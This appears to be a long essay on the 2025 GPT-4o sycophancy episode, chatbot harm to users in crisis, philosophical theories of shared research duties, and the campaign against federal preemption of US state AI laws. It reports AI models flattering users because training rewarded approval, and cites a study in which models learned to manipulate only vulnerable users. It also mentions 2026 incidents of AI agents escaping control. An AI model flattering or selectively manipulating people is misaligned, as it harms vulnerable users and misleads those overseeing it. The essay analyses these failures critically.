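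The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

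Some invented scores show how this can happen. An honest reply gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval makes up a share *w* of the total, the scores are:

*Honest reply: 0.8 − 0.5w*

*Flattering reply: 0.5 + 0.4w*

The flattering reply wins when *w* is more than a third. Training can therefore produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wants one.

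OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests, and the few users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI tested its most advanced models separately for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its own rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Other staff were researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

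Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted its numbers over this vague warning and released the model because users had liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call", and has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### What families allege and what laws require

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. They allege that ChatGPT's replies made Adam more dependent on it and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards, which broke its terms of use. Both accounts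 are the parties' claims, not findings. The April update can't have contributed to Adam's death, because he died two weeks before OpenAI released it.

Before the Raines' case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to go ahead, finding only that the allegations could support a claim if true. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Neither a settlement nor a company's denial establishes whether a chatbot caused a death.

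Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has required a similar procedure since November 2025.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first large-scale estimates of how many people are affected. Earlier that month, Altman had said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the numbers in the third column are based on that figure. The last column compares an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

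| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fall in undesired replies, as clinicians judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |

Adding the rows together could count the same person more than once, because one person can show several signs. The estimates are also uncertain, since even a small error rate can distort them a great deal when a sign is rare. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Of every 10,000 users, it flags about 14 who are at risk and 10 who aren't.

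The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and a good reply may have helped some of them. The improvements are encouraging, but OpenAI judged the replies by standards it wrote itself, and the clinicians who graded the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In the same announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Some of its earlier measures aimed to help people in immediate danger. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before replying.

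In 2026 OpenAI described further work on risks that become clear only over time, for example when the signs are spread across many of a person's messages. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence. OpenAI also said it might try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity. A technique for protecting people in distress could therefore help prevent catastrophes, so the two fields have good reason to follow each other's work in this area.

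### Who had studied the problem

The problem was less neglected than the two lists suggest. In a 2022 study, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika, a companion chatbot. They found users whose dependence on it harmed their mental health, including some who felt obliged to look after its supposed needs. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that the people whose ratings guide training sometimes preferred a persuasive, flattering answer to a correct one.

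Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues brought the two fields' concerns together in a November 2024 study. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate, and the models learned to manipulate those users to win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Five months later, OpenAI added user approval as a training signal for a product with many vulnerable users.

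OpenAI also had its own evidence. In August 2024 its *GPT‑4o System Card* reported that outside testers had looked for risks from anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as a person. The news report *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* quotes the card's observation that some early users' language "might indicate forming connections with the model". In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so the trial doesn't show whether heavy use caused the loneliness.

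By April 2025, researchers in both fields had described parts of the danger, and at least one team had studied those parts together. The clearest gap was that OpenAI had not turned this research into a test that new models had to pass. Outside researchers also lacked records of how real users changed over months, because only the companies hold them. This makes it hard to say that the division of labour between the fields caused the failure, though closer contact between them might have made the danger more obvious.

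### Who had a duty to notice

The philosopher Stephanie Collins's theory of which groups can have moral duties helps to separate what the company owed from what researchers owed, though Collins doesn't discuss chatbots. *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the opening chapter of Collins's book *Group Duties*, divides all groups into three kinds.

A *collective* is a group with a decision-making procedure that its members are committed to following and that can take moral considerations into account. The procedure draws on what members do but differs from how any of them decides privately. Members then carry out the group's decisions. A government is a collective, and so are three friends at a beach who agree on lunch by talking it over. The friends might choose pizza when none of them wants it, because each thinks the others do.

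A *coalition* has no such procedure, but its members, such as environmentalists, openly share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. The goal must be the same for everyone, so two tennis players who each want to win the same match are not a coalition around winning. Any other group is a *combination*, such as strangers walking down a street.

Collins argues that only a collective can have a duty of its own, because fulfilling a duty takes a decision and coalitions and combinations can't make one. When a collective has a duty, each member has a *membership duty* to use her role to help fulfill it. Members of coalitions and combinations may instead have coordination duties, which are duties to act in light of what others are doing so that together they achieve what none achieves alone. Gendreau (2020) explains in *Group Duties*, a review of the book, that coordination duties arise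 only when no other group is better able to meet the need.

OpenAI is plainly a collective, and it had a duty to check whether its product would harm people. The testers who reported their unease did at least part of their membership duty. The managers who weighed that report against the user ratings had a duty to investigate it. Because OpenAI made and released the model, its duty to check was a duty not to harm people as well as a duty to help them. The lack of a warning from an ethics conference doesn't excuse the company.

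Each research field is closer to a coalition than to a collective. AI ethics researchers broadly want AI systems in use not to wrong people, and safety researchers broadly want AI to do what people intend, but neither field has a procedure that could commit all its members to studying chatbots. A conference committee has a procedure for deciding its own programme, so it is a collective inside a coalition and can have a duty to make room for papers that need reviewers from both fields.

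The two fields together are harder to classify, but they are probably a combination that could easily become a coalition. Collins allows a coalition's goal to be tacit, as when everyone in a café wants no bomb to go off there, and by that standard almost everyone in both fields shares the goal of keeping chatbots from worsening a user's crisis. But a coalition's members must also be disposed to act together, and most papers in either field never mention the other.

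The difference between a coalition and a combination affects how a specialist should reason. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model becomes more flattering as a conversation gets longer. Within her own coalition, she can assume her colleagues will do their part, so she can publish and expect someone to test other models. In a combination, she must do what seems best given how others are likely to behave. Psychologists who study loneliness probably won't read her paper, so she should send it to them.

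Sometimes specialists in the two fields will need to do more than write to each other. A long study of several companies' users would need money, clinicians, engineers and rules for protecting private conversations. *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), an earlier paper by Collins, argues that when only a collective could act and none exists, individuals may have duties to take steps towards forming one, and that the new collective then has the duty to act. A specialist might begin by asking a psychologist and a lawyer to help her plan the study, and proposing how the group will make decisions. She doesn't have to finish the study alone, or start it at all if a public health agency is better placed to run it.

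### Whether researchers can hold a duty together

Collins's critics think that groups without a decision procedure can also have duties, or that their members can hold a duty jointly. If Collins is right, the two fields had no shared duty, and each researcher could have failed only in her own duties.

Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, describes two hikers who find a third trapped under a tree that neither can lift alone. If each will help only if the other does, both may stand and wait. Schwenkenbecher thinks they should use we-reasoning, in which each hiker asks what the two of them can do together, concludes that they should lift the tree, and then goes to help.

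Researchers can face a similar choice when they plan studies. In the next table, which uses invented values, a safety team and a group of psychologists each decide whether to study long or short conversations. Their results are useful only if both groups choose the same length, and they would learn more from long conversations.

| | Psychologists study long conversations | Psychologists study short conversations |
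|---|---|---|
| **Safety team studies long conversations** | 10 | 0 |
| **Safety team studies short conversations** | 0 | 3 |

The safety team's best response is to match whatever the psychologists choose, which gives it no clear answer about what to do. If it asks instead what both groups together should do, it chooses long conversations. A critic might reply that estimating probabilities works just as well here, since long conversations are the better bet as long as the team thinks there is at least a 23% chance that the psychologists will choose them. Schwenkenbecher answers that we-reasoning also supports cooperation in other games, where estimating probabilities doesn't.

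According to Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations*, people have a collective obligation when they meet three conditions:

- There is a morally important problem that they can address together but not individually.
- Conscientious thought leads all of them, or enough of them, to believe that some joint course of action is morally best.
- Enough of them can work out what to do, individually or jointly, to carry it out.

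The April update doesn't clearly satisfy the first condition, because OpenAI could have fixed it without any outside researcher. The long-term effects of chatbots across the industry fit that condition better. By late 2024, enough had been published for a careful reader who knew both literatures to see that joint work was needed. The last condition is the hardest for thousands of strangers to satisfy, so any joint duty probably fell on a few dozen researchers who could contact one another. Each of them would have had to consider first what the group could do, and then do her part in it.

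Schwenkenbecher also thinks that people should gather the evidence they need and supply evidence that others need, which is the most practical part of the view for a specialist. For example, an engineer who knows that training rewards approval and a psychiatrist who knows how a person with mania reacts to constant agreement should tell each other, because neither may know what the other does.

*The Epistemology of Group Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2020), a reply to Collins, argues that what people can know matters more than which kind of group they are in. When a friend fell from a horse, Schwenkenbecher and another rider instantly divided the tasks, one holding the horses and the other attending to the friend. On Collins's scheme, exchanging glances would have left them a coalition, but saying "You take care of the horses" made them a collective. It is strange that a few spoken words should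 decide whether their group had a duty to help. By the same reasoning, two researchers who know about a danger can share a duty to act on it without founding an organization.

One objection to jointly held duties concerns blame. Albertzart (2021), in *Getting Our Act Together*, a review of Schwenkenbecher's book, asks who deserves blame if researchers fail in a duty they held together. Blaming the group seems pointless if it isn't an agent, since it can't react or reform. Blaming people only for their own failures leaves nobody to blame for the joint one. If all the members share the blame, some of it falls on people who did all they could, such as researchers who published warnings that everyone else ignored. The problem is serious, but it concerns how to judge people afterwards more than what they should do beforehand.

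Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, goes further than Schwenkenbecher, holding that even an unorganized group can be an agent with an obligation. In a case from Collins, strangers on a beach can save a swimmer only by forming a human chain. Suppose they are all so lazy that nobody moves. Collins must say that each stranger wrongly failed to try to organize the others, even though trying would have achieved nothing. Aas thinks it simpler to say that the group failed to save the swimmer.

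Each member of such a group must either do her part or be ready to do it if she becomes sure enough that others will do theirs. Aas takes from Robert Goodin the worry that people could otherwise excuse each other by all being unwilling. Aas imagines the bodyguards of the emperor Caligula, who can remove him only by acting together but can't safely discuss it. A guard does no wrong if he waits because he can't count on the others, but he does wrong if he wouldn't join them even if they acted.

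A safety researcher may reasonably doubt that any ethics researcher wants to work with her on dependence, but on this view she still has to be ready to reply if one writes to her. If the fields have no easy way to find willing partners, she should also be ready to help create one. Unlike the guards, she would risk very little by asking. But Aas requires that this readiness be reasonably likely to lead to action, which is much more plausible for 20 researchers planning a study than for two whole fields.

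### Björnsson on noticing

*Group duties without decision-making procedures*, by Björnsson, argues that Collins fails to show that only groups with an agreed way of making decisions can have duties. Collins holds that fulfilling a duty requires a decision. In Björnsson's example, however, Fara is busy with a project when she notices, without deciding to, that Jakob is in distress and starts wondering how to help. If "decision" is defined loosely enough to cover this, strangers who form a human chain step by step can make decisions too, though they never agreed on a procedure.

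Björnsson also thinks Collins's account of coordination duties requires the wrong things. In one case, passengers sitting quietly on a small ferry after work could capsize it if they all moved sideways together. They plausibly have a duty not to, but none of them has to coordinate anything. In another, three people could save a swimmer together, but two would refuse whatever happened. On Collins's account, the third would still have to signal a willingness to help, though the signal could make no difference.

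Björnsson instead proposes that a group is obligated to do something if it is morally important and would happen, in a normal way, if the members cared as much as morality can demand of them. Caring includes tending to notice what affects the people one cares about and making an effort to help them.

OpenAI meets this test easily. If its staff had cared enough about vulnerable users, they would very likely have tested for flattery or delayed the update. Academics couldn't have stopped the release however much they cared, so the research fields meet the test only for smaller tasks, such as making sure that the company and regulators received a clear summary of what was already known. Björnsson's view counts against a specialist who sees distress in her own data and thinks only about her project, though it doesn't require every specialist to study distress.

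Of these theories, Björnsson's best explains the duty to notice, since nobody can decide to look for a danger they haven't thought of. Collins's is more useful once someone has noticed the danger, because it focuses on whoever can make a decision. OpenAI had someone who could decide for it, but the fields did not.

### One person's part

Even if researchers share a duty, each of them still has to work out their own part in it. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares the problem to dividing a birthday cake. The guests together have a claim to the whole cake, but deciding how much Fernando gets requires a further principle, such as equal shares. Schulz calls this kind of principle a distributive scheme. A student climate society with a duty to organize a protest likewise has to settle whether Aisha paints the banner or writes to the authorities.

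Schulz thinks a duty to coordinate doesn't solve this. Such a duty requires people to see that the work gets done, which amounts to requiring them to work out who should do what. Dividing the work equally won't help either. If a new test for dependence took 600 hours to build and 20,000 researchers split the work evenly, each would owe less than two minutes, and nobody can build part of a test in two minutes.

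Goodin proposed a better principle in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), which is that people have special responsibilities to those who are vulnerable to their actions and choices. The more someone depends on you, the greater your responsibility. If people depend on a group, its members should organize a scheme to protect them. A user in crisis depends above all on the company that trains the model and sees the conversation. An outside researcher has much less influence over what happens to that user, unless the researcher has evidence that nobody else has.

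In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young examined harms that many people produce while following accepted rules, such as poor conditions in clothing factories. She distinguished liability, which applies to those who did wrong, from a forward-looking responsibility shared by everyone who contributes to an unjust process. To judge what she should do, a person can consider her power over the process, the privileges she gets from it, her interest in changing it, and her ability to act through existing groups.

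Young's test gives more responsibility to an engineer whose employer profits from the time users spend chatting than to a university ethicist who studies credit scores. An official of a psychologists' association may have no power over how chatbots are trained, but she can ask thousands of members what they see in their patients. Young's criterion of interest is hard to apply here because it gives victims a share of the responsibility for change, which is reasonable for a parents' campaign but not for a person in crisis. Her approach also supplements liability rather than replacing it, so a company that breaks the law can't spread its responsibility across everyone who has published on chatbots.

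Goodin's principle should come first when people are in danger, because it quickly identifies who can protect them. Young's considerations are more useful for slower work, such as setting common standards for companies. Both allow a specialist to spend most of her time on her own subject. But she has a duty to notice harm that her work reveals, because she may be the only one who can see it, and paying attention takes little away from her other work.

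The duty to report depends on what she has found. If she finds a person she can identify who seems to be in immediate danger while reading conversations for a study, she is like the passer-by alone with a collapsed stranger, and must alert someone who can help that day. A study should have a procedure for this before it begins. If she finds a general weakness, such as flattery that increases over long conversations, she should tell the company which model and setting she used so its staff can repeat the test, and ask whether anyone there is responsible for the problem. If the company ignores a serious danger, she has a reason to go to a regulator or publish, without revealing any user's private conversations.

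People at a company have a stronger version of this duty, because many of their jobs include watching for such problems. But OpenAI's testers had already reported that something was off, so urging them to be more observant would not have helped. Managers could instead be required to name one person who answers each warning in writing before a release and has the authority to delay the release.

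## The campaign against overriding American state AI laws

Since 2025 the White House and Republicans in Congress have tried to override state AI laws. Child safety groups, a teachers' union, disability organizations and groups worried about AI catastrophe have campaigned together against this. Although their causes differ, they came together quickly because the proposal threatened all of them.

Preemption is the constitutional principle that federal law overrides state law. Congress can use it to set a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, which states may raise but not lower. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, however weak the federal rules are. FOSI's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* recommends a floor for online safety that states can build on.

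Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters welcomed uniform standards in place of "a fifty-state patchwork". The concern is reasonable when a company trains one model for the whole country. But Congress has passed few AI laws, so overriding the states' laws could leave little in their place.

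### From a moratorium to three rival bills

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, a Senate committee rewrote it so that only states that complied could get money from a federal broadband programme. Encode AI, which campaigns on both present and catastrophic harms, joined Common Sense Media and other children's groups in leading 140 organizations against it. Zweifel-Keegan recalled in *A view from DC* that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter and narrower version but withdrew her support a day later. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

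Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a new attempt that November. On 5 December child safety groups asked President Trump not to sign an executive order directing federal agencies to penalize states for regulating AI. Their letter appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). Trump issued a preemption order that month anyway. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so preemption still required an act of Congress. The White House published a framework for legislation on 20 March 2026, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026).

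In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had helped defeat it, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted state laws for three years. In return, a federal agency would license independent auditors to check how companies manage catastrophic risks, and companies would have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

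Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for catastrophic risk, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. The clause covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs. The ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law did not allow states to do.

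A state law requiring chatbot operators to protect children could fail in the same way if operators can comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also override the Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier rules on algorithmic bias, so a deal about catastrophic risk could cancel protections unrelated to that risk.

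The sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), this version still overrode state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) but explicitly spared child safety laws and some others. A draft bill by Anthropic, which *Politico* published in October, had similar exceptions. It would have overridden the catastrophic risk laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The federal government would have needed a court order to block a model. Hashim argued that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

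By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. None of the three proposals is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's latest FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

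### Who signed with whom

Many of the groups that acted together signed one or more of three letters to members of Congress. Tech Oversight (2026) published a letter on 5 March opposing a House bill on children's online safety that contained several preemption clauses. On 21 May, Tech Oversight (2026) published another urging Trahan to reject any preemption deal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a letter on 16 September asking the Senate for binding safety standards and a floor that states could build on. The table lists some of the signatories.

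| Letter | Child safety | Labour | Civil rights | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | ParentsTogether Action, Parents RISE | American Federation of Teachers | Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund | Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, Encode AI |
| 21 May | Fairplay, Mothers Against Media Addiction | American Federation of Teachers, National Employment Law Project | Equal Rights Advocates, American Association of People with Disabilities | Future of Life Institute, Encode AI |
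| 16 September | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us | None | None | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute, ARI, Encode AI |

Some groups signed letters that were mostly about another group's cause. Three groups that work on catastrophic risk signed the March letter, which dealt mainly with social media and children. In May the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, signed a text that named laws on deepfakes and children but none on catastrophe. Conversely, in September Common Sense Media signed a letter that put catastrophic risk first and left children's chatbot rules for later.

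Discrimination received less attention, and none of the three letters mentions it. The civil rights signatories were mostly disability and women's organizations, and the NAACP, for example, signed none of the letters. Such groups could still have opposed preemption through separate campaigns. But a coalition, like a research field, can neglect a concern, and this coalition had few obvious defenders of laws against biased hiring.

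### Offers that could split the coalition

A group that cares only about catastrophe could accept a federal catastrophe law in exchange for cancelling state laws on discrimination or children. A children's group could make the opposite trade. People outside the coalition proposed both trades.

Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written before the 2026 midterm elections, recommended strong federal rules on frontier AI in exchange for preempting state laws on that subject and some others. Leicht expected jobs and child safety to dominate AI politics, which would leave frontier safety advocates as minor partners of groups with little reason to make sacrifices for them. If industry demanded the removal of a frontier safety clause from a popular bill, those groups might agree.

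The June draft offered roughly this trade, and ARI refused it. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie objected on ARI's behalf that the draft endangered state laws protecting artists, children and civil rights. In July ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed some changes but still objected to the preemption clause, according to ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*. Because ARI also campaigns on present harms, its refusal is weaker evidence about specialists than the Future of Life Institute's signature in May.

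Other organizations praised the July bill, including the Alliance for a Better Future, whose statement Capitol Releases reproduces. By then the bill left state children's laws in place. A catastrophic risk group that supported it was mostly trading state laws on catastrophic risk for a federal one. Bullock calls this one-to-one preemption and considers it a very reasonable compromise. Allies would give up much less under the July bill than under the June draft.

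The White House's March framework covered child safety but not algorithmic bias or loss of control, and Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* interpreted it as an attempt to divide the people worried about AI. In June the White House was negotiating with Blackburn over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. According to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, Congress would in return pass age verification rules, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with unauthorized digital copies of people.

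Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that children's advocates were uncomfortable with this. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, said in Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), "Preemption should not be a part of it, period." Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies was less absolute, saying in The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* that the wording on preemption would decide the matter and that Cochrane's colleagues would oppose a broad version. The talks continued into July, when Trump reportedly met Republican senators about the package, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026).

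### What allies owe one another

These groups are a coalition in Collins's sense. They share a goal but have no procedure for making decisions that bind them all, so nobody could order a member to refuse a deal. Allies may still have duties to one another, some much more demanding than others.

The least demanding duty is to be honest about the other group's cause. Allies plan around what they tell each other, so a false statement can make a partner waste effort or leave a law undefended. Leicht suggested that safety groups with close ties to the coalition could voice "mild alibi reservations" about a deal while telling congressional offices that they weren't fighting it. A children's group would then count on opposition that didn't exist. A group can keep a negotiation confidential without pretending to oppose the deal, which answers the best objection, that nobody can negotiate entirely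 in public. It can also keep its doubts about a partner's cause to itself, as long as it doesn't tell a senator that the cause is trivial.

Sharing information is a little harder. Allies can't coordinate unless each knows what threatens the others, and specialists often see different dangers. A parents' group might not realize that a clause about "development" could cancel a chatbot law, while a lawyer who works on frontier AI could explain it in an hour. But congressional staff show people drafts in confidence and will stop if the drafts leak. A group can often warn its partner about the problem without sharing the text. It should think carefully before making any promise that would prevent it from giving even that warning about a clause that would harm its partner.

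An ally should also consult its partners before making a deal in which they would lose something. They know which protections matter most to them and may see an easy way to save them. The exceptions for children's laws in the July bill show that a change of wording can prevent much of the loss. The main objection is Leicht's reason for secrecy, that people who hear of a deal early can block it before anyone knows whether it would work. That may justify consulting late, but not waiting until the deal is done. Consulting partners doesn't give them a veto. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation signed the March and May letters and attended a White House meeting in June about the children's package. It betrayed nobody by attending, but if the talks had become serious, it should have asked its allies what they stood to lose.

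The hardest question about allies' duties is whether one must refuse a deal that its partner can't accept. In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. The groups that fought the moratorium together gave each other bargaining power, so a catastrophic risk group that traded away the children's laws would be using power its partners had helped it gain.

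Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't create obligations for others just by giving them benefits. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and each spends a day entertaining the street. You enjoy listening, but you never agreed to take a turn, so you needn't give up a day when yours comes. Nozick's objection applies to a group that gained from the moratorium's defeat without joining the campaign, but not to one that told Trahan in the May letter to reject any deal that preempted state laws. Other signatories could reasonably take that as a commitment.

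Lobbying for a bill that overrides a law protecting children is also worse than ceasing to defend that law, because a group has a duty not to harm another group's cause whether or not the two are allies.

The most demanding obligation is to spend effort on the other group's behalf. It rests on reciprocity. Common Sense Media lent its name to a catastrophic risk campaign in September, so it can fairly ask for help when a children's bill is in trouble. But donors gave each group money for a particular purpose, and a group that worked equally on every partner's cause would no longer be a specialist. An ally therefore owes roughly what it has received, such as a signature or a day of legal advice, rather than a new programme of work.

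### Trading with people who have different values

In "Moral Trade" (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord described how two people with different moral views can cooperate without adopting each other's causes, by making an exchange that each thinks improves the world. For example, someone who cares mainly about poverty gives up meat, and in return a vegetarian donates to a poverty charity. Each makes a sacrifice they consider small and gets something they consider more important.

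A promise to refuse side deals can also be a moral trade. In an example with invented numbers, each of two groups values a full gain for its own cause at 10 points and a full gain for its partner's cause at 2. Full losses subtract the same amounts. A joint bill would give each cause half a gain, which is worth 5 + 1 = 6 points to each group.

| What Congress does | Catastrophic risk group | Children's group |
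|---|---|---|
| Passes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Passes a catastrophe law and cancels state children's laws | +8 | −8 |
| Passes a children's law and cancels state catastrophe laws | −8 | +8 |
| Passes the joint bill | +6 | +6 |

Suppose that without a promise, one group will accept a side deal and Congress will pass it, and that each group is equally likely to get the offer. Each group's expected value is then 0. If both promise to refuse, the joint bill has a 40% chance of passing, so each group's expected value is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Each group promises to protect a cause it values only slightly, and in return its partner protects the cause it values most.

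Keeping the promise is harder than making it, because refusing a later offer worth 8 would leave the catastrophic risk group with an expected 2.4. According to Ord, the parties to such a trade must trust that each will do as it promised, and that each wouldn't have done the same thing without the trade. The groups can partly check whether promises are kept, because they can see who supports a bill, though they can't hear a private call to a congressional office. It is harder to check what a group would have done without the trade. A children's group that would have refused preemption anyway gives up nothing by promising to refuse it.

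Unequal power can also give the stronger group less reason to make the promise. If the children's group has an 80% chance of getting the offer, it expects (0.8 × 8) − (0.2 × 8) = 4.8 without a promise, compared with 2.4 with one. The promise benefits it only if its chance of being the favoured partner is below 65%. The White House was courting children's groups while leaving catastrophic risk out of its framework, so Leicht's warning about minor partners is serious. The weaker group can offer something else, such as technical advice, but it can't rely on self-interest alone to keep a stronger ally loyal.

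### Agreeing on a law without agreeing why

Moral trade is most useful when groups want different things. Much of the campaign did not require it, because the groups wanted the same thing for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized." For instance, people may agree, without settling who is right, on a law to protect an endangered species even if one thinks humans have duties to nature and another hopes the species will yield a medicine.

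Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in "Bridging the Gap" (2021). They argued that people concerned with near-term AI problems and people concerned with long-term ones could work together on selected policies while keeping their own views. Opposing preemption is a good example. A parent who wants to save a chatbot law and a catastrophic risk researcher who wants to save California's reporting rules can work together without agreeing on the chance of extinction.

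Such agreements work less well once the groups have to say what they want instead. Leicht observed that child safety groups and unions easily agree that a ten-year moratorium is a bad idea, but have little reason to support one another's specific proposals. The letters partly fit this pattern, since the teachers' union signed the two that opposed bills or deals but not the September letter, which set out positive demands for frontier AI. The union may have had other reasons for not signing, and Common Sense Media did sign, so agreeing on a shared proposal is possible, though harder.

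Such an agreement can even include people who think a partner's other goals are harmful. Oakland Privacy and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation both signed the May letter. A privacy campaigner may regard age verification as surveillance, while a children's campaigner may think it essential. They can defend state laws together and still oppose each other on age verification. They owe each other honesty and information about the laws they are defending, but neither has to work for a policy it believes will hurt people. If a partner's main cause seems harmful, as longtermism did to Gebru and colleagues, the agreement should be narrow and both groups should state its limits publicly.

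### When the stakes might justify a side deal

Someone who puts a high probability on catastrophe may think the stakes are too high to put loyalty to allies first. If a federal law lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive. Such a law might seem worth three years without some state laws on children.

But the deal should get credit only for what the group couldn't achieve without it. If there is a 75% chance of passing the same law later without cancelling the children's laws, the deal saves an expected 2,000 lives rather than 8,000, not counting any that would be lost during the delay. The people who lose the state protections also have a complaint, however many lives the deal saves, because they never agreed to give them up for the federal law.

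Events in 2026 count against making the deal early. After a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped control, members of Congress proposed stronger federal rules without preemption. Leicht had argued that public concern would not make frontier safety laws more likely and that even alarming incidents short of disaster would not be enough. Bullock rejected the June draft mainly because it would have blocked future state laws as the risks grew, so the draft might have been a bad bargain even for someone who cared only about catastrophe.

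Leicht could still turn out to be right, because none of the December bills has passed. Bullock also argued that federal agencies need years to build the expertise to regulate advanced AI, and a law passed in the summer would have started that work. A catastrophic risk group could defend a side deal if the danger were close, the law were likely to reduce it substantially, and the sponsors had refused every version that spared the other protections. It should then tell its allies before committing, ask for the shortest possible override, and help them win back what they lost. The June draft didn't meet this standard, because the sponsors showed a month later that they could spare the children's laws.
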